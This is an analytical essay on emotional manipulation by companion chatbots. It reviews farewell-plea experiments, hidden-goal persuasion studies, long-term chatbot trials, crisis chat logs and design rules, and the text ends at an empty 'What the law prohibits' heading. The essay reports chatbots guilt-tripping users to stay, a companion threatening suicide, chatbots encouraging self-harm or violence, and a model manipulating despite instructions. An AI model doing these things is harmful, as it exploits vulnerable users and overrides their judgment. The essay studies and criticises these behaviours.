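| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
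|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something still to say | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Role-plays holding the user back | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

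All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The paper's headline claim, that such farewells boost engagement by up to 14 times, is based on the number of messages people sent after this reply. The ratio is large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost no messages. The difference was about three messages and 80 seconds. That is far less than Ana's forty minutes, but the experiment had a ten-minute limit.

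The reply most like the plea to Ana, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", kept people for the shortest time of the five. This is evidence against the result of the invented trial of three replies to "goodnight", in which the line about loneliness did better than the remark about the best part of the story. But participants had known Jessie for only a quarter of an hour, and De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to work only in a closer relationship, which Ana has.

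To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them afterwards how curious, angry or guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how enjoyable they had thought continuing would be. They tested whether each reply raised a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly continued for longer. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the reply that hinted there was more to say. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, but not why they spent more time. This fits what psychologists call reactance, the urge to push back when someone threatens one's freedom. Guilt and enjoyment did not help to explain any of the effects.

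The evidence that feelings such as curiosity made people stay is weaker than the evidence that they stayed. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, and someone who had stayed for five minutes might conclude afterwards that she must have been curious.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After a chatbot role-played grabbing one person's arm, the person said they might come back "after 8:00 pm EST". So some of the extra engagement was people repeating their goodbyes, though it still shows that politeness towards a machine can delay people who are trying to leave.

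In the second experiment, 1,160 people from a nationally representative sample talked with the chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes and then got either the neutral reply or the hint. The hint again kept people longer, and it worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment unchanged. This replicates the strongest result of the first experiment, but the same team ran both experiments with the same sort of chatbot. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

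The experiments show that the wording of a reply can keep people in a conversation longer. They don't show that anyone stayed against their own judgment, because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. Some surely wanted to stop talking to Jessie after 15 minutes, but others may have had no reason to leave, and those who stayed to hear one more thing may have been content to hear it.

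### What it costs the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read a single goodbye followed by one of the replies. Replies with role-played restraint or claims of need made people much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. They also raised ratings of how much the company deserved to be sued, from 17 out of 100 to 37 for restraint and 31 for claims of need.

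The hint at something still to say did not detectably worsen any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company guided by these results would drop the line about loneliness and keep the hint, which also held people in the conversation longest. Concern for its reputation might therefore lead the company to make its app less creepy without making it easier to leave. But the participants were predicting their reactions to an imaginary product, and people who are fond of a companion app may be more forgiving.

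### Experiments on changing people's judgment

Other researchers have tested whether a chatbot can change what people think is best. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, assigned 233 people to either financial or emotional decisions. Each person considered three hypothetical situations, such as a purchase or a quarrel, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional situations, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting or blaming oneself.

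People rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. One version of the chatbot tried to help them. Another had a hidden goal of steering them to a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The main outcome was how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Chatbot | Financial: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: switched to a harmful option |
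|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% or 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% or 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Two of the financial cells contain two figures because the paper's abstract and results section differ. The effect is large with either set. Many participants also switched to worse financial choices after using the helpful chatbot, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the 60% alone.

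Giving the chatbot a list of tactics led to almost no additional harmful switches. A chatbot with a hidden goal can apparently manipulate people without being given such a list, at least when the stakes are imaginary. The chatbot with the list used guilt in only 5% of its messages about emotional decisions and relied much more on making people feel good. In each group that talked to a manipulative chatbot, over three quarters of people called it helpful.

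The study was small, with about 39 people in each of the six combinations of chatbot and topic, so the gap between 12.8% and 42.3% could be much narrower or wider in another sample.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Others read cards that argued for one side. Everyone then rated their opinion again and had the chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

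In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such tactics with instructions to use them and 8.8% with only the goal. The two versions usually changed opinions and actions about equally often. Both did better than the cards on most measures in finance and policy. In health, the goal-only version strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did.

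Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear were less likely to change people's minds or actions. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt is ineffective. The researchers also didn't assign individual tactics at random or correct for the number of correlations they tested. Disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on a person's surroundings were associated with more change in belief, but these correlations have the same limitations.

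The comparison with cards shows only what a one-sided conversation adds to one-sided reading, and some of that effect may be ordinary persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues accordingly call their measure "persuasive efficacy". They didn't test companionship, but they suggest it for later work.

Unlike the farewell experiments, both experiments recorded beforehand what people thought best, but they then measured whether that judgment changed. In the policy experiments, the petition always matched the person's final opinion, so nobody could sign against their own judgment. The results are therefore relevant to the version of Ana's story in which the plea persuades her that sleep hardly matters, but have little relevance to the one in which she stays while thinking she should go. Because the researchers explained the deception at the end, the results also can't show whether people would have changed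 their minds back by the next morning.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

An influence that takes a minute of someone's time tonight could matter more if it works every night. In 2012, Facebook ran an early large test of repeated emotional influence by altering users' feeds. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly less positively themselves. The effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations, which is detectable in a sample that large but too small for anyone to notice in a single person.

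Recent trials last longer and use chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic the person liked.

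People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, allowing for how they had scored at the start. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more because of it, so this result doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely.

People were randomly assigned a type of chatbot, so its effect on time spent is clearer. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. Speech is slower than reading, which may account for much of the difference between text and voice. People spent about 36 seconds more a day with the expressive voice than with the neutral one.

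Fang and colleagues also report that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. This comparison is less secure than it looks, because voice itself lengthened conversations. Someone who spent six minutes a day on text was keener than average, while someone who spent six minutes on voice was about average. Matching people by time therefore compares different sorts of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

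The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small fall in loneliness across all participants could be due to the season. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included such a group, randomly assigning people to three weeks of either Replika or an activity without AI.

The strongest successor to the MIT trial varied the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour. They added or subtracted different amounts of the pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely warm. In Britain, 2,028 adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 had only one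 conversation.

The researchers distinguished liking, which is how pleasant people find something, from wanting, which is how strongly they are drawn to it. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. People who had used the warm versions also became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used the cold ones.

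The effect was greatest for a moderately warm model, and extreme warmth put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were warmer. The typical 2025 model was about halfway between neutral and the version people became most attached to.

At the end, participants could skip the farewell or spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked with the model only once. Warm versions of the model had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing compared with cold ones. People who had talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

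About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because about a quarter would show the same pattern if each person's liking and wanting drifted up or down at random. Comparing groups is more useful. The pattern was more common with warm versions, by about one extra person in every 23, and with warm versions combined with personal conversations, by about one extra person in every 11.

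This is the best experimental support so far for one part of the worry about impulses. Mele argued that the strength of a desire need not match how highly a person values its object, and in this study desire and liking diverged over a month. But people can like something less and still judge it best, as when someone enjoys running less and less but rightly thinks they should run. The researchers also fixed the timetable, so nobody could stay up too late with the chatbot. Sadness at parting from it needn't conflict with any decision.

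The two four-week trials had different results for personal conversations. In the MIT trial, these conversations were associated with less emotional dependence than conversations on any topic. In the British trial, they led to more reliance than conversations about politics. The results may be compatible, since the trials used different comparison groups and questions. It is not yet clear that talking to a chatbot about one's feelings makes dependence more likely.

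### Records of conversations that went wrong

Trials screen and monitor their participants, so they are poorly suited to finding rare cases of severe harm. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues instead obtained 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. One of them had died by suicide.

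The researchers looked for people who reported harm, partly through a support group, and then left out records with no apparent delusions. Given this selection, it is unsurprising that all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient. The percentages describe what chatbots write in conversations like these, but not how often such conversations happen. Without similar records from people who weren't harmed, they also can't show whether flattery or declarations of love contributed to the harm.

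The figures are most useful as a record of how chatbots responded to users in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed them to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed thoughts of violence against others in 82 messages. The paper gives 17% in one place as the share of these cases in which the chatbot encouraged or assisted violence, and 33% in another as the share in which it encouraged violent thoughts. Either rate would be alarming, but a few people could account for many of the messages.

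Moore's team checked every message in those two categories by hand. For the rest they relied on a language model's labels, which matched the human majority in 78% of a test sample. They also give the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Citing the study, Ifländer and colleagues write of over 391,000 conversations, but that is the number of messages, which came from 4,761 conversations.

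These users came to believe that they had made a great discovery or awakened a mind, and acted on that belief, so most of them don't seem to have acted against their judgment. Their cases are closer to Ana's two years on, when she no longer sets herself a bedtime, than to the goodnight case.

Interviews provide an example closer to the goodnight case. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika once her exam was over. She recalled that the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything", and she began to think that perhaps she shouldn't delete it. In Holton's terms, the farewell led her to reconsider her resolution.

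A man wanted to give up Kindroid, another companion app, but couldn't keep to his decision because the characters looked so alive when they waved or moved their mouths. This is the closest any of these studies comes to documenting an affective system overriding someone's will, and the characters didn't plead with him to stay. However, the evidence is one man's recollection, and he may since have decided that he was wrong to want to leave.

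When a woman in the study tried to break up with a character on Character.ai, it threatened to kill itself. She was frightened, the relationship ended, and she told the interviewers she was scared to try another. Chen and Hiniker recruited on social media and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so their interviews show that these things happen and what they are like, but not how common they are.

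### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies recorded when people thought it best to stop and then tested whether an emotional message kept them past that time. Staying longer isn't the same as acting against one's judgment, so the central claim about Ana remains untested. An experiment could test it in five steps:

1. In the afternoon, people who already use a companion app write down when they think it would be best to stop that evening, and why.
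2. They use the app as usual, at home and without payment for the time they spend on it.
3. When they say goodbye at or after the chosen time, the app gives either a neutral farewell or an emotional one, picked at random.
4. The app records when they actually leave.
5. The next day, the researchers show them the conversation, explain how they chose the farewell, and ask two questions: whether they think they were right to stay, and whether they accept having been influenced in this way.

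The main result would be the share of each group who stayed well past their time and thought the next day that they shouldn't have. If it was 8% after a neutral farewell and 13% after an emotional one, the emotional farewell would have caused about five such evenings per hundred people. The researchers would need about 590 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

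Researchers should count everyone who said goodbye in each group, including those who left at once. Comparing only the people who stayed would repeat the mistake of matching people by time, because a plea may keep people who would have left after a neutral reply.

A person might answer the two questions at the end differently. Ana might be glad she stayed, because the conversation turned out well, and still resent the guilt that kept her there. If most people accepted both the extra time and the influence, the worry about impulses would look much less serious, even if the farewell added many minutes. If many regretted staying, that would support the worry, though tiredness can make anyone regret a late night. The note from the afternoon would show whether they held the same view before they were tired.

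Even then, the experiment couldn't distinguish people who stayed while thinking they should leave from people who briefly came to think staying was best. To tell them apart, the app would have to ask people during the extra time what they thought it best to do. The question might itself prompt them to leave, so the researchers should ask only a randomly chosen half of each group and compare the two halves. Writing down a stopping time could also strengthen people's resolve, which would make the experiment underestimate the emotional farewell's effect in ordinary life.

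To help test for compulsion, the researchers could also promise some people five pounds for leaving on time. If nearly all of them left promptly despite the plea, most people who stayed without the offer could probably have left too, which would suggest weakness of will or a change of mind. If many still stayed, the researchers would have to take compulsion more seriously, although some of these people might value the conversation at more than five pounds.

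## Which emotional influences a designer may build in

Even a perfect experiment on farewells wouldn't show whether Ana's company may use one that works. Hardly any philosopher thinks manipulation is always wrong, so for nearly all of them, classifying the plea as manipulation wouldn't be enough to rule it out.

### Whether manipulation is always wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. If an interrogator can manipulate her into revealing where it is, few people would say that he shouldn't. One response is that manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator is right to manipulate her, but he ought to ask politely if that would get him the location just as quickly.

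Another response is that manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and the presumption doesn't apply in some settings. A footballer who feints left and runs right doesn't need an excuse, and neither does a playwright who makes the audience cry. Marcia Baron combines the two responses. She thinks that the presumption sometimes doesn't apply, and that where it does, something more important can still outweigh the wrong.

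Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is neither wrong nor bad in itself. He points out that none of the features that might make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. But every case could still have at least one such feature, so Cohen needs examples that have none. A host who calms a nervous guest with a soft voice and a seat by the fire may be one, though many people wouldn't call that manipulation.

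Cohen calls manipulation a "social lubricant" because it eases awkwardness where reasoning would fail or make things worse, but accepts that it is often bad. When a host says "You're leaving already?", the guest learns that she was welcome, and the two will find it easier to meet again. This defence doesn't help Ana's company much, because there was no awkwardness between Ana and her app until the app pleaded with her.

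Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other. A good reason for stricter standards is that a company can repeat a plea on a huge scale.

Sophie Gibert holds that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. *Manipulation in Work and Play* replies that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default, and that Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people dispute which tactics are acceptable. The default matters to a designer because it determines who has to give reasons. If manipulation is wrong by default, the company must justify the plea before using it; if it isn't, Ana must show afterwards what was wrong with the plea. It seems fairer to expect the company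 to give reasons, because it has the test results and she doesn't.

### Why it is wrong when it is wrong

Harm is the most obvious explanation, since Ana lost sleep, but it can't be the whole explanation because people also object to manipulation that benefits its target. Lost autonomy is similarly incomplete, because manipulation can increase a person's autonomy. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more career options and makes her better at examining herself.

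A third explanation is disrespect. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason serves them as well as a good one if it works. This fits a company that chose the line about loneliness because it beat "Sleep well" in a trial. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, rejects the claim that manipulation always shows disrespect, but he can accept that it sometimes does.

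The best explanation for why the timed plea seems worse than the open one is that it exploits a vulnerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that emotional desperation can make people especially easy to pressure, and that some tactics, such as making people doubt their own judgment, leave them more vulnerable to the next attempt. An app that waits for Ana's loneliest evenings exploits a vulnerability she already has. If it also discouraged her from seeing friends, it would make her more vulnerable to later pleas.

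*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that people who care about dignity and people who care about welfare can agree that manipulation is wrong. Its welfare argument is that people probably know the most about their own lives, and manipulation replaces their choices with those of outsiders. Ana knows what time her first meeting is and how she feels after six hours' sleep, while the company knows only that she is still typing.

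All of these explanations count against the plea to Ana, so her company gains nothing by choosing among them. The explanations differ more on products that push people towards something they have decided to do.

### What emotional technology is good for

Joe, the smoker, has set a date to quit and installed a coaching app. When he reports a craving, the coach shows him the diseased lung from the health agency's film and says that it will be disappointed if he smokes. Tom, tired of losing his temper online, has started telling a therapy chatbot about insults before he answers them. The chatbot replies that a remark like that would hurt anyone and asks what happened. By the time he has explained, he is usually calm enough not to reply to the insult.

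Like the computer piano teacher, both products act on people's feelings to help them do what they have decided to do. A designer could use Holton's distinction between rehearsing a resolution and reconsidering it to build such a coach. "You decided this on Sunday" reminds Joe of his resolution, whereas "Are you sure you want to smoke?" invites him to reconsider it.

Cowie thinks that any balanced discussion should start from benefits like these. Affective computing can give people better experiences and spare them the distress that emotionally clumsy systems cause, so it serves what utilitarians regard as the basic moral aim, the greatest happiness. Cowie also argues that respect for people includes politeness, which consists largely of smiles, nods and kind words. If Ana's app answered "goodnight" with "Session terminated", it would be rude even though it wouldn't be manipulating her.

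Some critics see no moral value in making people feel better, perhaps because they care only about rational choice or think technology should deal with more serious problems. Cowie points out that these critics see only risks because they have ruled out the main benefit in advance, and he says others should press them to admit this. That is fair, but people can object to the app without sharing that view. Ana can value a pleasant conversation highly and still resent an app that uses her fondness for it to keep her from going to bed.

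### A golden rule for persuasion

Designers need a rule that separates Joe's coach and Tom's chatbot from Ana's farewell. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, whom Cowie quotes, adapted the golden rule in 1999. Under their version, the creators of a persuasive technology should never try to persuade anyone of something they themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of.

Designers differ from users, which makes the rule unreliable. A designer who starts work at noon might be happy for an app to talk him into staying up, so the rule would let him build one that does this to Ana. It would also stop a contented smoker from building Joe's coach, because he wouldn't consent to anyone persuading him to quit. Cowie mentions the old complaint that the golden rule is a poor guide for judges and masochists, and suggests that it may also be a poor guide for people who love programming.

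The rule also limits only what a system persuades people of, not how it does so. Under the rule, a designer who would be glad to quit smoking could have the coach tell Joe that his next cigarette will kill him. The rule also doesn't settle whether Tom's chatbot may claim to be hurt on his behalf, since the designer may fully agree that Tom should calm down.

Designers could improve the rule by imagining that they had the user's aims and by including the method. They would then ask, "Would I accept this message, sent for this reason, if I had to be up at seven and had decided to stop at eleven?" This version forbids the plea, but designers would still be guessing what Ana would accept, even though the company could ask her.

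### Only what users can endorse

According to Cowie, Holger Baumann and Sabine Döring hold that emotion-oriented systems shouldn't do anything that users, as autonomous persons, "do not or cannot endorse". Their 2011 chapter, *Emotion-oriented systems and the autonomy of persons*, was mainly about how systems use information on people's emotional states, but the principle applies just as well to what a system says.

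It forbids the plea, because Ana doesn't accept that way of keeping her. Joe's case depends on when someone asks him. On Sunday he endorses the coach's disappointment, but on Wednesday, with a cigarette in his hand, he swears at it. The words "as autonomous persons" suggest that the answer he gives on Sunday should count. That is usually sensible, though Emily's calm judgment that she should finish her chemistry doctorate misled her.

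The philosopher Greenspan considers the suggestion that manipulation is justified only when the target would endorse the means as well as the end. Including the means is useful because Joe, who wants to quit, might still be furious to learn that the coach had invented a message from his daughter. Greenspan suggests that in trivial cases it may be enough that the person could laugh it off.

Suppose Tom's chatbot tells him, truthfully, that he started the quarrel, and he doesn't endorse this that evening. If the principle required his agreement at the time, it would forbid honest criticism, which some models already give too little of to lonely or angry users. If it requires only that he would agree on reflection, the designer again has to guess what he would accept, and some guesses make the company more money than others.

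The principle works worst when the system has shaped the user's endorsement, as Ana's app may have done after two years. Klenk describes a related case, in which an AI system changes its users' views of what counts as manipulation until they accept hidden influence as ordinary persuasion, and argues that designers and regulators shouldn't then entirely revise their own theory of manipulation to match. For the same reason, a company shouldn't treat a survey of its most devoted users as proof that they endorse its methods. Most of the people who hated the pleas have left, and the pleas may have changed those who stayed.

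A company could reduce this problem by describing its methods to people before they start and recording what they think. It could also ask people who have quit. Neither step is foolproof, but if Ana said beforehand that she would hate an app that acted hurt, the company could hardly rely on her later approval.

### Consent given in advance

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Joe does something similar when he asks the coach on Sunday to be hard on him on Wednesday. Consent is easier to check than endorsement because a person gives it at a particular time and a company can record it. Klenk leaves open whether consent makes manipulation permissible, even when users willingly adopt a health assistant's manipulative tactics. If an adult has asked for a particular kind of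 pressure, it is hard to see who else would have grounds to complain.

But the consent has to be specific. If Ana once ticked a box that said "We may use emotional language to enrich your experience", she did not agree to the plea. The company would have had to show her the sentence about loneliness and explain that it would appear when she tried to leave. Most people would then decline, so a company would presumably prefer the vaguer wording.

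Rules for switching the coach off are harder to get right. If Joe can switch it off at once, he will do it in the middle of a craving, when he most needs it. If he can't switch it off at all, he is bound by a decision that he may have good reason to change. A short delay is a reasonable compromise. If Joe's cravings usually pass within ten minutes, the coach could stop sending disappointed messages ten minutes after he asks, and check the next day whether he wants them back. For a product that upsets people as badly as some of the companion apps in the interviews did, even ten minutes would be too long.

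Consent also requires explaining the influence to the user, and the explanation may remove the benefit. *Feeling Machines* (2025) recommends persistent notices on emotional AI, with stronger ones in mental health, education and caregiving. One proposed notice says that the system "may simulate emotional understanding but does not replace human support or care". Tom might calm down less if this notice appeared under every sympathetic message. The IEEE committee's guidance on affective computing (2017), written by members of an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE, instead allows some systems, such as those for emotional therapy, to be opaque during use, provided that responsible people can inspect how they work.

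The chatbot's makers could explain everything to Tom before he begins and remind him between conversations, but not in the middle of a rage. If he would have refused the treatment had he understood it, its success doesn't justify hiding how it works. Disclosure may also reduce the benefit less than one might expect. Ana knows that her app is software, and its plea still moves her. If her reaction is typical, Tom will keep most of the comfort after learning the truth, but disclosure will also do little to protect Ana.

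Children can't give this kind of consent, and someone in a crisis may not be able to either. The IEEE committee recommends extra protections for vulnerable people when informed consent is impossible or not enough.

### Emotions that suit the system

In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that an AI system should evoke emotional reactions that suit its capacities and moral status, meaning whether and how much it matters morally for its own sake. This standard is based on what the system is rather than what the user wants.

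People overshoot when they respond to a system as if it had more capacity for welfare or a higher moral status than it does. One of the paper's examples is a parent who feels inclined to buy luxury features for a chatbot with money that should go to their children's emergency dental care. People undershoot when they respond as if a system mattered less than it does. If a company put a sentient, human-like mind in a plain box that could say only "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks", users might delete it without feeling bad about it.

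If Ana's app feels nothing, guilt about leaving it overshoots what the app warrants, so the policy forbids the plea. Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception for fiction and role-play, since it can be healthy to mourn a character in a film. The exception holds only if people's ordinary attitudes return when the fiction ends, and they mention safe words as one way to keep the boundary clear. Even if the app is interactive fiction, as the company might say, Ana's "goodnight" is in effect a safe word. An app that answers it with a plea, still in character, is stopping her from leaving the fiction.

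The policy has some advantages over rules about consent. It covers people whose feelings don't match what they know, such as users of an expressive robot labelled "I am not sentient". It also gives designers a reason to avoid pleas that most people resist. Schwitzgebel and Sebo report Kate Darling's suggestion that habitual callousness towards lifelike machines might make people more callous towards humans and animals. Nobody has settled whether this happens, but if it does, an app that pleads with its users could do some harm even to those who close it without hesitating.

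The policy misses influences that don't depend on a mistake about the system. Eagerness to finish a story is suitable in a conversation with software, and so is the curiosity that made people stay for one more thing in the farewell experiments. A company could therefore follow the policy and still keep Ana up by appealing to either feeling.

The policy is too strict about Joe's coach, whose disappointment overshoots even though Joe asked for it. But Schwitzgebel and Sebo don't think the policy should override everything else. They compare emotionally misaligned products to cigars, and suggest that perhaps the state should let adults buy such products if they are clearly labelled, but keep them from children. On that view, Joe may have his disappointed coach. Tom's chatbot can comply with the policy quite easily by saying "That would sting anyone", which comforts Tom without implying that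 the chatbot is sad for him.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the policy presupposes that people can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo anticipate this and suggest that a design should convey the uncertainty. Systems that are more likely to have moral standing could have more features such as faces and voices, and chatbots could say that experts disagree. That is sensible when Ana asks the app whether it has feelings. But as a farewell at eleven o'clock, "I don't know whether I can be lonely, but I might be" could be honest and still keep her up longer than a flat claim would. The anthropomorphism paper recommends avoiding interfaces that encourage users to infer consciousness from human-like behaviour and self-reports, which would rule out that farewell.

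A company could also comply perversely, by making an app that really was lonely. Ana's guilt might then be fitting, and the policy would allow the plea. Schwitzgebel and Sebo discuss a video game whose characters only appear to suffer, and say it would be perverse for its makers to fix the mismatch by creating characters who really suffer. They accept that the policy must therefore be supplemented with other moral principles.

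| Rule | Plea to Ana | Joe's disappointed coach | Tom's sympathetic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | Depends on the designer's own habits | Allowed if the designer would want to quit | Allowed if the designer would want to calm down |
| User endorsement | Forbidden, unless the app has changed what Ana endorses | Allowed if Joe's calm view counts | Allowed, but honest criticism may not be |
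| Advance consent | Forbidden unless she asked for it | Allowed until Joe withdraws | Allowed, though the explanation may weaken it |
| Emotional alignment | Forbidden if the app feels nothing | Needs a special justification | Allowed if it doesn't pretend to feel |

The rules fail in different cases, so a designer can rely on one where another fails. The app's hint that it has one more thing to say passes the test of emotional alignment, but Ana never agreed to it and wouldn't endorse it as a way to keep her up. The coach's disappointment fails that test, but it is acceptable because Joe specifically asked for it, as long as he can change his mind. The rules also allow Ana's app to be warm. If she has told it about her bedtime, it could say at eleven, "You wanted to be asleep by now. Tell me the rest tomorrow." That message also uses her fondness for the app, but to help her keep her decision.

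### What engineers and AI companies recommend

The IEEE committee's guidance, which represents its members' opinions and not a position of the IEEE, relies heavily on permission. The committee recommends that systems nudge people, or subtly change their behaviour, only if users have explicitly opted in. Users should also be able to tell a nudge towards healthy eating from one that exploits an imbalance of power for profit. The committee also recommends keeping records of nudges and, where feasible, of how users respond, which would help to show whether a farewell keeps people up.

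For intimate systems, the guidance rules out psychological manipulation "unless the user is made aware they are being manipulated", and adds "opt-in" in brackets. This treats awareness and agreement as the same thing, but Ana is aware without having agreed. The guidance also defines emotional manipulation as influence intended to seize control at someone's expense, so it may not cover a plea that a model learned in training without anyone intending it. A separate recommendation is more useful here. It says that intimate systems shouldn't be designed in a way that isolates users from other people.

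The committee considers deception generally acceptable when it benefits the person deceived and not the system, for instance in search and rescue or care for children and the elderly. The designer must give a justification, an external authority must approve it, and users must opt in and know the context in which the system may deceive them. Joe's coach could meet these conditions. Ana's company would find it hard to persuade an outside authority that the plea was for her benefit, so external approval is probably the most valuable condition.

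Some AI companies have published documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses and permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It also bars businesses that build on Claude from using it to manipulate users against their interests. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI aims to prevent interactions that encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

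These documents restrict the content of an influence more than the IEEE committee does, and rely less on permission. The plea to Ana would break both, since her guilt isn't an accurate response to anything and the plea encourages her reliance. Joe's coach is a less clear case because, although its disappointment isn't accurate either, he requested the performance. Anthropic wants its models to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's wellbeing is. It judges reliance on a model partly by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. This is close to Baumann and Döring's principle and has the same problem when the product itself has shaped the person's endorsement.

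A published document also describes only what a company wants its models to do. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the model sometimes used manipulative tactics even when the researchers had told it not to deceive. And a companion app may run on a model from a company that has published no such document.

### Whether chatbots should avoid emojis

Carissa Véliz (2023), a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a much simpler rule in *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis*. She argued that chatbots shouldn't use emotive language, including emojis, and should be noticeably different from humans. She was responding to a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that it loved him, tried to convince him that he didn't love his wife, and added a kissing emoji.

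Véliz points out that people respond instinctively to anything that looks like a face, even a cartoon. In one study, people using an honesty box paid more for their tea and coffee when a photograph of eyes was nearby. Véliz concedes that chatbots can also express feelings in words, but thinks emojis are arguably more powerful, since people wouldn't have invented them if words had been enough. Humans manipulate each other too, but others can usually guess their motives and hold them to account. A chatbot that sends a laughing emoji isn't laughing, and Véliz thinks it can't be amused.

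The photograph is weaker evidence than it appears, since it may have worked by making people feel watched rather than sympathetic to a machine. But the rule has a practical advantage, because a company can check for emojis automatically, whereas it can't easily check what a user would endorse. The rule would also do little harm to the chatbots that Véliz mainly had in mind, which are supposed to provide information and don't need emojis to do so.

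Klenk argues that the words in a message don't reveal whether it is manipulative, which is a reason to doubt that a ban on emotive language would help much. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, depending on why someone says it. By the same reasoning, the ban would block harmless messages and miss manipulative ones. It would stop Tom's chatbot from saying that it was sorry to hear about his day, which is often just politeness. It would also stop the plea about loneliness, but not the hint at one more thing to say, which contains no emoji and hardly any emotive language.

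It would be better to regulate how companion apps respond when users leave. Unless users have asked for something else, the app could answer a goodbye with a goodbye and then send nothing more until they return. "Sleep well" would be fine, even with a moon emoji.

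## What the law prohibits

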